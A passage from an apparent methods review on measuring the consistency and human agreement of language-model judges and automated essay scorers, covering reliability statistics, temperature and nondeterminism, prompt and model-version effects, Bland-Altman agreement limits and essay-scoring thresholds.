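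Even small errors in an average score can matter when the models being compared are close. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 answers per task ten times. The confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking.

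### Krippendorff's alpha

Many judges return a label or a preference rather than a number. Krippendorff's alpha can handle these, as well as texts for which some runs failed. It compares the disagreement between runs on the same text with the disagreement expected if scores were paired at random across all texts:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Alpha depends on how the researcher measures disagreement. With squared differences, the table of six texts gives an observed disagreement of 0.67 and an expected disagreement of 8.24, so alpha is 0.92, close to the ICC. If any two different scores count as equally far apart, alpha is only 0.62. Treating all differences as equal suits unordered categories but is too harsh for a 10-point scale. For Likert items, researchers usually use an ordinal version, which considers only the order of the scores.

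The correction for chance matters most when one label dominates. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives the example of a label that applies 95% of the time. Two raters who assigned labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 90.5% of texts, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models as judges three times each, with the same prompt and settings. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations, each judge compared the replies of two models and picked a winner or declared a tie. On SummaC, each judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article.

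| Judge | Alpha on MT-Bench | Alpha on SummaC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.265 | 0.326 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 0.507 | 0.628 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.563 | 0.788 |

None of the judges reached an alpha of 0.8, which Haldar and Hockenmaier treat as the usual threshold for good agreement. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench conversations. Alpha did not change significantly in preliminary experiments with up to ten runs, so using only three runs does not explain the low values.

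The judges' stability also depended on which quality of the text they were scoring. When they scored summaries from 1 to 5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly stable on coherence and factual consistency but very unstable on fluency, possibly because modern summaries are nearly all fluent. Scores would then bunch near the top of the scale, and a few stray scores could sharply lower alpha, as the single 8 lowered the ICC of the rater that otherwise gave only 7s.

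### McDonald's omega

McDonald's omega comes from questionnaire research, where several questions measure one trait but some measure it better than others. Applied to a rater, it treats each run as a question. A statistical model estimates a loading λ for each run, which expresses how strongly that run reflects what all the runs have in common, and an error variance θ. If errors on different runs are unrelated,

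omega = (sum of λ)² / ((sum of λ)² + sum of θ)

Omega is most useful when the runs differ in reliability, such as when each uses a different prompt. When the same prompt is simply rerun, the loadings and error variances should be equal across runs, and omega reduces to the Spearman-Brown formula applied to all the runs together. Omega therefore measures the reliability of the runs' total score, which can be much higher than the reliability of any single run.

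*Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) used omega to make an early case against judging on a single run. The study took 55 questions from three benchmarks, each with five candidate answers, and had each of three small models choose the best answer 100 times, using a different random seed (the number that starts a random sequence) each time. At temperatures from 0.25 to 1, omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

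Those values are hard to interpret. If omega were 0.70 for the total of 100 runs, the reliability of one run would be about 0.02, so its choices would be almost random. The judges also answered with letters, and the order of the candidate answers varied by question, so any numbers assigned to the letters are arbitrary. For one of the models, omega on two benchmarks was higher at temperature 1 than at 0.25, although more random sampling should make runs less alike. Alpha for unordered categories would have suited these data better.

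A simpler demonstration in the same paper is more convincing. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty calculated how often the three judges agreed in each of 100 repetitions, using questions from a single benchmark. Half of the results fell between 0.395 and 0.469, but the full range was 0.167 to 1.00. Someone who ran the comparison once would probably have got a typical result, but could have concluded that the judges agreed perfectly.

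Judgments were more stable when the task was clearer. When the same judges only had to mark answers right or wrong against a supplied correct answer, omega was about 0.99.

### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power of 1/temperature and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to the score "7" and 40% to "8". At temperature 1, two runs match 52% of the time. At 0.5, the probabilities become 69% and 31%, and two runs match 57% of the time. At temperature 0, the model always writes "7", so the runs always match.

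High stability at temperature 0 therefore comes largely from the setting. In all three cases, the model's probability was split between 7 and 8, and its average over many runs at temperature 1 would be 7.4. At temperature 0 it gives 7 every time, which is 0.4 points below that average. Lowering the temperature has turned run error into method variance, which more runs cannot remove. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty call this "fixed randomness". In their experiment, omega was exactly 1 at temperature 0 for every judge and benchmark.

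Haldar and Hockenmaier's results on SummaC fit this explanation. They compared the judges' balanced accuracy on one run, on a majority vote of three runs, and with sampling switched off. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries.

| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
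| DeepSeek-R1 (a distilled version) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Without sampling, each judge always gave the same verdict but was no more accurate than in a typical single run with sampling. A majority vote over repeated runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching sampling off harms performance, but the losses were no larger than the standard deviation between single runs, so they may not reflect real harm.

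A rater's run error can depend heavily on temperature. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a judge scored 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of a single reply's scores rose from 0.07 at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The rank correlation between the average scores and the replies' known levels of sycophancy stayed at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. This correlation was easier to maintain because the replies came from three widely separated levels and averaging five runs removed much of the noise.

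Sunkavalli scored essays at temperature 0.7 and repeated part of the scoring at 0. Random sampling accounted for between 38% and 100% of the variance between runs, depending on the model. Even at 0.7, nine of the twelve models needed only one run to reach a reliability of 0.80, and the other three needed two. Changing the temperature moved no model's average score by more than 9 points out of 1,000, so it affected the spread of scores much more than their average.

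A stability figure is hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), gave 94% of items the same score on all three runs at temperature 0, with an ICC(3,1) of 0.977. GPT-OSS-120B's figure in *ListQA* was lower, at 86% to 90%, but may well be the stronger result because it came from five runs at temperature 0.7. The simplest rule is to test a rater at the temperature people will use.

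### Why scores still change at temperature 0

Claude Haiku 4.5 did not repeat every score at temperature 0, so that setting does not remove all randomness. Thinking Machines attributes such variation to server load, which changes the order of rounded additions. A server processes several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the hardware divides up the arithmetic. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch, but the user cannot control which batch a request joins. Setting a random seed does not help, because it fixes the sampling but not the arithmetic.

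Engineers can write the calculations so that batch size does not affect the output. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines did this for the model Qwen3-8B and obtained identical outputs on 1,000 runs, but that the system processed 61.5% less text per second. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a version for the serving program SGLang with an average slowdown of 34%. This version also accepts a seed for each request, so a researcher can reproduce a run even above temperature 0.

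Commercial services rarely guarantee identical outputs, perhaps partly because doing so slows them down. In tests for *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required repeatable output forced its whole batch through slower calculations, which cut the batch's speed by 56%.

Outputs can also vary for reasons other than batching. In the experiments in *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), every request ran alone, so batching could not vary, but outputs could still differ depending on whether the server reused stored calculations from an earlier request with the same opening. This matters especially for automated raters, whose prompts often begin with the same long rubric. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that ran a model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points.

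At temperature 0, judges' verdicts usually vary little between trials, but the amount differs by model and question. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports that judges in earlier work repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0, and as few as 70% at temperature 1. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of trials that disagreed with the majority verdict from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. On one question, half of GPT-4.1-mini's trials still disagreed with the majority at temperature 0.

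The paper attributes these remaining flips to the service's hardware and batching. But it randomised the order of the two answers across trials, and GPT-4o-mini significantly favoured whichever came first. Some of the flips may therefore be repeatable effects of position. A test could separate the two by measuring run error with the order fixed, then swapping the order to measure the effect of position.

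### Rewording the prompt

*The Coin Flip Judge?* also tested two prompts with the same meaning, one of which added step-by-step instructions. Each model judged ten questions 20 times under each prompt, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 comparisons. The wording may not have caused all five changes, because a majority of 20 trials can flip by chance when a model's verdicts are almost evenly split. Repeating each prompt in two separate batches would show how often the majority flips by chance.

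The effect of rubric wording can differ between languages. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the models kept nearly the same order from most lenient to most severe on the Portuguese essays, with a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two versions. On the English essays the correlation was only 0.56, so a bias estimated with one English prompt may not apply to another.

Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, changed the prompt more drastically. They had Gemini 1 score summaries and chatbot replies under four prompts: a bare request, one with definitions, one with scored examples, and one asking for step-by-step reasoning. They treated the four prompts as four raters, and alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.78 across the qualities scored in summaries and from 0.41 to 0.85 across those scored in replies. These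 figures combine the effect of the prompt with ordinary error between runs, so they probably understate how consistent the model was across wordings.

The same model was consistent across honest rewordings of the prompt but far less robust to misleading information. When the prompt gave a false human rating from the opposite end of the scale, only 3% to 31% of the model's summary scores, depending on the quality being rated, matched those it had given without the false rating.

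Rewriting a prompt can also make scores more stable. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge records of AI agents at work, and found an average alpha of 0.77 over repeated runs. The least consistent judge, which assessed the quality of the agents' plans, had an initial alpha of 0.628. An automated search for prompts that reduced the standard deviation of its scores raised its alpha to 0.814. The successful prompts often contained more detailed rubrics with explicit scoring criteria.

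Such a search needs a safeguard, because a prompt telling the judge to give every plan a 7 would reduce the standard deviation to 0. If the new prompt had worked that way, alpha would have fallen sharply, but it rose. The rise doesn't show whether the explicit criteria capture the quality of a plan or only something easier to score consistently.

### Changing the model version

The 133-point shift mentioned earlier was the largest of five that Sunkavalli found by scoring the same Portuguese essays with older and newer models. In the other four pairs, average scores rose by 45 and 125 points and fell by 19 and 71. Average scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5, then fell by 133 from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6. A school that switched graders from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two years would have recorded a fall of 0.74 standard deviations of the human scores, even if its students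 wrote equally well in both years.

All the models ran on one company's platform, so some of these shifts may come from changes in the serving software rather than in the models. The remedy for users of the scores is the same either way. A service may also change a model without renaming it, or withdraw it. One of Sunkavalli's twelve models became unavailable partway through the study.

To detect such changes, Sunkavalli recommends rescoring a fixed set of essays on a schedule. Comparing each essay's new score with its old one removes the differences between essays, so the set can be small. In simulations based on his data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, with false alarms in about 5% of checks. Detecting the 19-point shift reliably took about 100 essays, so a school should base the size of its set on the smallest shift that would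 affect its decisions.

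## Measuring agreement with another method

To measure agreement, a researcher needs a second set of scores for the same texts. This second set can come from people, from another language model, or from the same rater asked in a different way, for example to pick the better of two texts instead of giving each a number. The usefulness of an agreement figure depends largely on how independent the two sets of scores are.

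### Choosing the reference method

An automated rater is usually compared with human raters, because its scores usually stand in for theirs. The human scores are independent only if the human raters don't know the automated scores. In spring 2024, an automated engine scored about 9.7 million answers on Texas's reading and writing tests, and people also scored about 28% of them. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* explains that the human scorers did not see the engine's scores.

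The rater also should not be trained on the scores used as the reference. The Texas engine was trained on human scores, so its developers held back about 15% of the human-scored answers to evaluate it. This stops an engine from matching the reference by memorising scores, but the engine still learns the scorers' preferences. If they reward length regardless of quality, the engine will too, and its agreement with them will rise.

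A model without such training may have different preferences. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, compared five open models with human scores on three sets of essays. In one set, written by American school students, human scores had a correlation of 0.71 with word count, compared with 0.47 for the scores of the best model, Llama 3.1 70B. The agreement between the model and the human raters cannot show whether people overrate long essays or the long essays in this set are better.

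Human scores can also leak into a prompt. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), seven models and two human raters scored 30 emails by American students of Chinese. One of the raters prepared the models' prompts, and some of the example scores in them were that rater's own. If the models had picked up that rater's habits from the examples, they should have agreed better with that rater than with the other. Only three of the seven did, so the leak seems to have had little effect, though 30 emails are too few to be sure.

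Another language model is a cheaper but much less independent reference. Jung, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Model Size, Temperature, and Prompt Style Affect LLM-Human Assessment Score Alignment*, had two OpenAI models score 21 medical students' interviews with fictional patients. Four versions of the smaller model, which differed only in temperature and prompt, agreed with one another at ICCs of 0.60 to 0.81 but with the human raters at below 0.20. Versions of the larger model reached 0.41 to 0.57 with the human raters, who agreed with each other at 0.45. These figures are imprecise because there were only 21 students, but the gap between the smaller model's agreement with itself and its agreement with the human raters is too wide to dismiss.

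Using models from different companies does not guarantee independence either. In *Through the Judge's Eyes* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek rated how engaging short stories were. Their ICC with one another was 0.88, but their average ICC with human ratings was 0.51. With more detailed instructions, agreement among the models fell to about 0.82 and agreement with people rose to 0.56. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the original instructions had led the models to share a bias. The changes were small, but they suggest that agreement among models is not a good substitute for agreement with people.

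A second model is therefore more useful for finding problems than for ruling them out. If two models disagree, at least one of them must be wrong about some texts, but they may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

### One set of scores, several statistics

Suppose a panel gives six texts the scores 3, 5, 5, 7, 7 and 9 on a 10-point scale. Rater C always scores one point too high and gives 4, 6, 6, 8, 8 and 10. Rater D alternates between one point too high and one point too low, and gives 4, 4, 6, 6, 8 and 8.

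Most essay-scoring studies report quadratic weighted kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient that penalises a difference by its square, so that a two-point miss counts four times as much as a one-point miss:

kappa = 1 − observed average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance

The expected disagreement is calculated by pairing every score from one method with every score from the other. For C, the observed disagreement is 1 and the expected disagreement is 8.33, so kappa is 0.88. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar formula, but it pools the scores from both methods before pairing them.

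The absolute-agreement ICC is the ICC(2,1) from the previous section, with two methods in place of repeated runs. The consistency form, ICC(3,1), would be 1 for C because bias does not affect it. Zhang and colleagues used the consistency form, but Jung and colleagues used absolute agreement, so their ICCs are not directly comparable.

The last two statistics, bias and the limits of agreement, are expressed in points. The limits are the bias plus or minus two standard deviations of the differences, and they should contain about 95% of the differences if these are normally distributed.

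| | Rater C (always one high) | Rater D (one high or one low) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Texts with identical scores | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Absolute-agreement ICC | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Bias | 1 point | 0 points |
| Limits of agreement | 1 to 1 | −2.2 to 2.2 |

C's scores correlate perfectly with the panel's but never match them. The one-point error lowers kappa and the ICC only slightly because it is small compared with the differences between texts. If we drop the best and worst texts, C's kappa falls to 0.67 and its ICC to 0.73, although C still scores each remaining text exactly one point too high.

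Kappa and the ICC also fail to distinguish C from D, whose errors need different fixes. Subtracting one point from C's scores would make them match the panel's on every text, but no constant adjustment would help D. Only the bias and the limits of agreement show this difference, so a study should report them alongside any coefficient.

### The flow-meter data

Limits of agreement come from medicine, where researchers often need to know whether a new instrument can replace an old one. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected to the common use of correlation to answer this question. To illustrate the problem, Bland measured how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out, in litres per minute, twice on a large meter and twice on a "mini" one.

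The first readings on the two meters correlated at 0.94. On average, the large meter read only 2.1 l/min lower than the mini meter, but the differences had a standard deviation of 38.8 l/min. The limits of agreement were therefore

−2.1 − 2 × 38.8 = −79.7 and −2.1 + 2 × 38.8 = 75.5

Two readings of the same person could thus differ by almost 80 l/min in either direction. Bland and Altman suggested that a difference of 10 l/min would not affect a patient's treatment, but only five of the 17 pairs of readings were that close. With so few people, the limits were uncertain by about 35 l/min each way, but even the most favourable values in that range would leave large discrepancies.

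The correlation between the meters was high because the people varied so much, with readings from under 200 to over 650 l/min. It fell to 0.88 among people below 500 l/min and 0.90 among those above. Bland and Altman wrote that it would be absurd to conclude from this that the meters agreed worse in each half than in the whole group. By contrast, when two ways to measure oxygen in the blood were compared, the limits of agreement were −2.0 and 2.8 percentage points, narrow enough for doctors to use the new method in place of the old one despite a small bias.

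Whether limits of agreement are narrow enough is a practical judgment, which Bland and Altman advised researchers to make before collecting data. *Assessing agreement between two measurement systems* (Stevens, Steiner and MacKay, 2015) cites reviews in which more than 90% of the studies using limits of agreement never stated how large a difference would be acceptable. A school could decide, for example, that a difference of five points out of 100 does not matter, and then report how often the rater and the panel score within five points of each other.

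### Separating repeat error from consistent differences

One cannot tell from the limits of agreement why two methods disagree. The flow meters might have given inconsistent readings for the same person, or each might have been consistent but read some people differently from the other. Bland's second readings can be used to estimate how much each cause contributed.

When the same person used the same meter twice, the differences between readings had a standard deviation of 21.6 l/min for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini meter. Each difference contains the error of two readings, so the error variance of a single reading is half the variance of the differences:

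- Large meter: 21.6² / 2 = 233
- Mini meter: 28.2² / 2 = 398

A comparison between the meters uses one reading from each. The variance of the differences is 38.8², or 1,505. If the meters' repeat errors are independent, they contribute 233 + 398 = 631 of this, or about two fifths. The other three fifths comes from differences between the meters that persist when the readings are repeated. For example, one person got readings of 178 and 165 on the large meter but 259 and 268 on the mini one.

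This remainder corresponds to the method variance of automated raters, and extra readings would not remove it. With unlimited readings on both meters, the standard deviation of the differences would fall only from 38.8 to about 30 l/min, and the limits of agreement would still be roughly −61 and 57 l/min.

The two-fifths figure is uncertain because it depends partly on one person, whose two readings on the mini meter were 364 and 460. Bland and Altman suspected a faulty measurement but kept the data. Without that person, repeat error would account for only about a quarter of the disagreement variance. Under either estimate, most of the disagreement is consistent across repeat readings.

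A stability test would not have revealed the disagreement between the meters, since the same readings imply a test-retest stability of about 0.98 for the large meter and 0.97 for the mini meter. Bland and Altman also warned that if the old method is erratic, even a perfect new method will disagree with it.

Stevens and colleagues see a serious danger in comparing methods without repeated readings, because a researcher cannot tell which method is noisier and may reject a new method that is more precise than the old one. They advise against comparing methods at all unless both have repeated readings. That seems too strict for someone who only wants to know how far a student's grade might differ from a teacher's, but it is sound advice for anyone who wants to explain or reduce the difference.

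Bland and Altman also recommended plotting the difference between two methods' scores against their average. For an automated rater, this plot can reveal whether scores are squeezed towards the middle, which a single bias figure would not show. But Stevens and colleagues show that if one method is noisier than the other, the differences will correlate with the averages even when neither method squeezes its scores. Repeated runs help here too, because they provide an estimate of each method's noise.

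### Several qualities, several methods

Many rubrics ask for separate scores for qualities such as content, organisation and grammar. A rater with a strong halo effect can give the same scores on a retest without distinguishing between the qualities. Detecting the effect requires at least two qualities and at least two methods. Campbell and Fiske proposed arranging all the correlations among such scores in a table called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

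One of their examples is Kelley and Krey's 1934 study, described earlier, which compared peer ratings of schoolchildren with a word-association test of the same four traits. The full matrix contains six kinds of correlation:

| What the correlation compares | Range |
|---|---|
| Peer ratings of one trait with themselves (reliability) | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Peer ratings of two different traits | 0.63 to 0.78 |
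| Word-association scores for one trait with themselves (reliability) | 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Word-association scores for two different traits | 0.18 to 0.37 |
| The same trait by the two methods | 0.10 to 0.16 |
| Different traits by the two methods | 0.01 to 0.16 |

The peer ratings were reliable, but ratings of courtesy correlated with ratings of honesty at 0.74, almost as highly as either set of ratings correlated with itself. The children seem to have rated their classmates mostly on a general impression. But polite children may really be more honest, and the peer ratings alone cannot rule that out.

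The last two rows provide the independent check. If both methods measured courtesy, the word-association score for courtesy should correlate more highly with peer ratings of courtesy than with peer ratings of other traits. It correlated at 0.13 with peer ratings of courtesy and at 0.14 with peer ratings of honesty. School drive was the only trait that correlated more highly with itself across methods than with any other trait, and that correlation was only 0.16. Correcting for measurement error would raise the four same-trait correlations only to between 0.18 and 0.28.

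Campbell and Fiske described the result as almost total invalidity. The matrix does not show how much each method contributed to this result, and a third method would have helped determine that. The word-association test may have measured almost nothing, in which case it was a poor check on the peer ratings.

Strong method effects can occur without a human judge. In another of Campbell and Fiske's examples, researchers measured animals' hunger and thirst with an activity wheel. The two measures correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). The wheel may have mainly measured how active the animals were.

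A matrix can expose a halo effect in an automated rater. Suppose a model and a panel both score essays for content and grammar. The model's content scores correlate at 0.55 with the panel's content scores and at 0.52 with the panel's grammar scores, so they contain little that is specific to content. The model's content and grammar scores also correlate with each other at 0.85, compared with only 0.40 for the panel's. Both of the model's scores probably reflect a single overall judgment of each essay.

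The design needs both methods and both qualities. If only the model's scores were available, the 0.85 could mean that good content and good grammar go together. The 0.55 would look like evidence that the model measures content if the comparison covered only content scores. If the panel also has a halo effect, all the correlations between the methods will rise, including those between different qualities. Campbell and Fiske therefore judged a same-trait correlation by how far it exceeds the others, rather than by its absolute size.

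### What essay-scoring studies report

The widest survey of agreement between language models and people is *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, completed in December 2025. It covers 65 studies that appeared between January 2022 and August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa was available for 38 of them and ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most values above 0.30. Correlations were available for another 22 and ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80.

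The synthesis gives no overall average because the studies used different statistics, and some reported only their best result while others reported an average or a full range. Averaging these would have mixed typical performance with best cases.

Results varied almost as much within some studies as between them. In one study, kappa ranged from 0.03 to 0.59 across combinations of model, prompt and essay set. In another, correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.83 across models. A general statement about how well language models agree with people would therefore be of little use to a school choosing a rater.

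Agreement tended to be higher for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5, for prompts with detailed rubrics and example essays than for those without, and for well-known public essay sets than for classroom writing. These are only correlations across studies. A study with a detailed rubric, for example, may also have had a better model or more careful human graders. Some models may also have seen the public essays during training, since those sets are old, but the synthesis did not test this.

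The evidence is also narrow. Of the studies, 32 used GPT-4 and 22 used GPT-3.5, and much stronger models have since replaced both. Essays were in English in 53 studies, and only three studies focused on elementary school children.

### The 2012 thresholds

Whether a given level of agreement is enough is an old question in the testing industry. In 2012, Williamson, Xi and Breyer of the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, published criteria for automated essay scoring:

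- Kappa or the correlation between automated and human scores should be at least 0.70.
- Agreement between the engine and a person should be less than 0.10 below agreement between two people.
- The average automated score should differ from the average human score by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explain that a correlation of 0.70 corresponds to about half of the variance in scores, since 0.70² is 0.49. The squared correlation is the engine's shared fraction times that of the human scores. If the human scores have a shared fraction of 0.80, the engine needs 0.61 to reach a correlation of 0.70. Noisier human scores make this threshold harder to meet. If their shared fraction is only 0.60, the engine needs 0.82.

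Casabianca and colleagues studied a statistic that avoids this problem, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE). It compares automated scores with T, the average score that human raters would give an answer over endless ratings:

PRMSE = 1 − average squared distance between automated score and T / Var(T)

A PRMSE of 1 means that the engine predicts T perfectly, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every answer the average score. Nobody can observe T, but a sample of answers with two human ratings each is enough to estimate the error in the human scores and subtract it. PRMSE can conflict with the older criteria. One test question had a kappa of 0.86 and almost no bias, but a PRMSE of only 0.25.

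The same researchers tested how much poor agreement affects students' results. They added noise to the automated scores on one short writing question in an English test with 11,532 takers, until kappa fell from 0.90 to 0.57. On the full test of 32 questions, 97% of students still got the same performance level as with human scoring. On a 16-question version, 90% did, compared with 99% before the noise. The harm from a rater with a given kappa therefore depends on how much its scores count towards the result, which a fixed threshold does not account for.

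However, the 2012 criteria are still widely used, and Casabianca and colleagues wrote in 2023 that large testing programmes relied heavily on them. In 2024, the Texas Education Agency applied all three and a 2015 rule that the engine's rate of exact matches with human scores may be at most 5.25 percentage points below the rate between two people. In a random sample of answers, the engine met the criteria on every question. The 65-study synthesis also used the 0.70 threshold, and many of its results fell below it.

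The criteria are useful as a warning sign, particularly the comparison with agreement between two people, which partly accounts for noise in human scores. They do not establish that a rater measures writing quality, because an engine could meet all three by reproducing its scorers' preferences.

### Prompts and rubrics

An agreement figure belongs to a model together with its instructions. Kucia and colleagues tested two prompts on each of their three essay sets. One named only the qualities to score and the scale, and the other included the full rubric. For Llama 3.1 70B, the longer prompt helped with overall scores but not with separate scores for several qualities:

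| Essay set | What the model scored | Kappa, short prompt | Kappa, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 | One overall score | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| ELLIPSE | Six qualities | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| DREsS | Three qualities | 0.41 | 0.39 |

All five models did better with the full rubric on ASAP 2.0 and with the short prompt on DREsS. On ELLIPSE, two models did better with the short prompt, two did better with the full rubric, and one did equally well with both. Kucia and colleagues suggest that several long descriptions in one prompt interfere with one another. They could have tested this by asking for a score on one quality at a time. The essay sets also differed in their writers and scales, so the number of qualities may not fully explain the results.

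Kappa understated how much the full rubric improved the model's scoring on ASAP 2.0. The model's bias shrank from −0.39 to −0.05 points on a six-point scale, and the share of essays it gave exactly the human score rose from 17% to 47%. Kappa rose only from 0.53 to 0.60, because it penalizes one-point misses only lightly.

Scores for separate qualities, such as grammar and content, show the difference between raters C and D in real data. With the short prompt, Llama 3.1 70B scored grammar in the ELLIPSE essays about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale, and kappa was 0.20. Correcting the bias would remove much of that disagreement. For content in the DREsS essays, the bias was only 0.18 points but kappa was still 0.39, so correcting the bias would improve agreement little. Five essays were enough to detect the grammar bias, while some smaller biases took hundreds.

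Human scores can also help improve the instructions given to models. Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning model rate texts repeatedly, kept the reasoning that led to the score a person had given, and had a language model turn it into clearer instructions. They then tested the four commercial models on new texts across eight rating tasks. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of texts that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, setting ties aside. The average tau between models and people rose from 0.316 to 0.361, a modest gain that left agreement low.

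Some plausible changes to a prompt make agreement worse. Jung and colleagues found that telling a model to act as a medical expert moved its scores further above the experts' scores, although they had expected it to bring the two closer. At low temperature, the smaller model's average rose from 3.5 to almost 3.8 on a five-point scale, while the human average was 3.2.

### Direct scores and pairwise comparisons

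People often find it easier to decide which of two texts is better than to give each one a number. Pairwise comparison uses this ability, and a statistical model then converts the choices into scores. The most common one, the Bradley-Terry model, assigns each text a strength z and assumes that

probability that text i beats text j = e^(z_i) / (e^(z_i) + e^(z_j))

A text should win 73% of the time against a text one unit weaker, and 88% of the time against a text two units weaker. The computer finds the strengths that best fit all the choices. This method takes more work than direct scoring because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, although a sample of pairs is usually enough.

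*Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on three sets of political texts: survey answers about immigration, campaign advertisements, and statements in congressional hearings. People had compared the survey answers for fear, the advertisements for negativity, and the statements for grandstanding. The strengths from these human comparisons served as the reference.

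When language models score texts directly, they tend to use only a few of the numbers on the scale, a problem that pairwise comparison avoids. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8 out of 9. Averaging all the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, can recover some of the lost detail. In the temperature example, where the model's probability was split between 7 and 8, the weighted score would be 7.4 instead of 7.

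With this weighting, direct scoring did at least as well as pairwise comparison. The table gives rank correlations with the human reference for Qwen 2.5 72B, with five examples in the prompt:

| Texts | Pairwise comparison | Direct scoring, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Fear in survey answers | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Negativity in advertisements | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Grandstanding in hearings | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Without the weighting, pairwise comparison was generally better. If a provider does not disclose token probabilities, users may therefore still have reason to choose pairwise comparison. They could instead average the scores from repeated runs at a temperature above 0, which approximates the weighted score.

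Human scores also depend on how the question is asked. Experts' direct scores had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the human pairwise results for the survey answers and 0.85 for the advertisements. Licht and colleagues found that Qwen's direct scores matched these pairwise results slightly better than the experts' direct scores did. A model's disagreement with a reference may thus come partly from how the reference scores were collected, and it would be unfair to expect near-perfect agreement when two human methods fall well short of it.

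Comparing one model's direct scores with its pairwise choices is a weak test of its accuracy, because a model biased towards long texts will probably show that bias in both formats. The comparison is more useful for finding problems with the scale, such as a model using only a few of the available numbers.

A high rank correlation does not rule out such problems. When Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B scored the advertisements without examples, their rank correlations with the reference were 0.91 and 0.89. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, however, Llama's typical error was 0.29, compared with 0.13 for Qwen, because so many of Llama's scores were near the ends of the scale. Either model could rank the advertisements much as the reference did, but Llama's scores would be a poor guide to how much more negative one advertisement was than another.

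Licht and colleagues also examined pairs of survey answers that a model and the human reference had ranked very differently. Four annotators, including two of the study's authors, judged a sample of these pairs again. They sided with the model in the vast majority of cases, so some of the model's apparent errors were errors in the human reference.

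## What human ratings achieve on the same tests

Human scores also contain errors, so an automated rater's coefficients are hard to judge without the same coefficients for people. A stability of 0.80, for example, is higher than most personality test questions reach when people answer them twice.

Much of the evidence comes from questionnaires in which people rate themselves. This evidence gives an idea of how noisy a single human answer is and how consistent people can be without agreeing with anyone else. A benchmark for an essay-scoring program has to come from people who have scored the same texts twice.

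### Answering one question twice

The General Social Survey is a long-running survey of American adults. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the core items in the General Social Survey*, used panels that answered its questions three times, two years apart. Antoun and Cernat (2026), in *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures*, analysed similar panels totalling 341,506 people in seven countries. Both studies adjust for real changes in people's circumstances and opinions, using a method described below.

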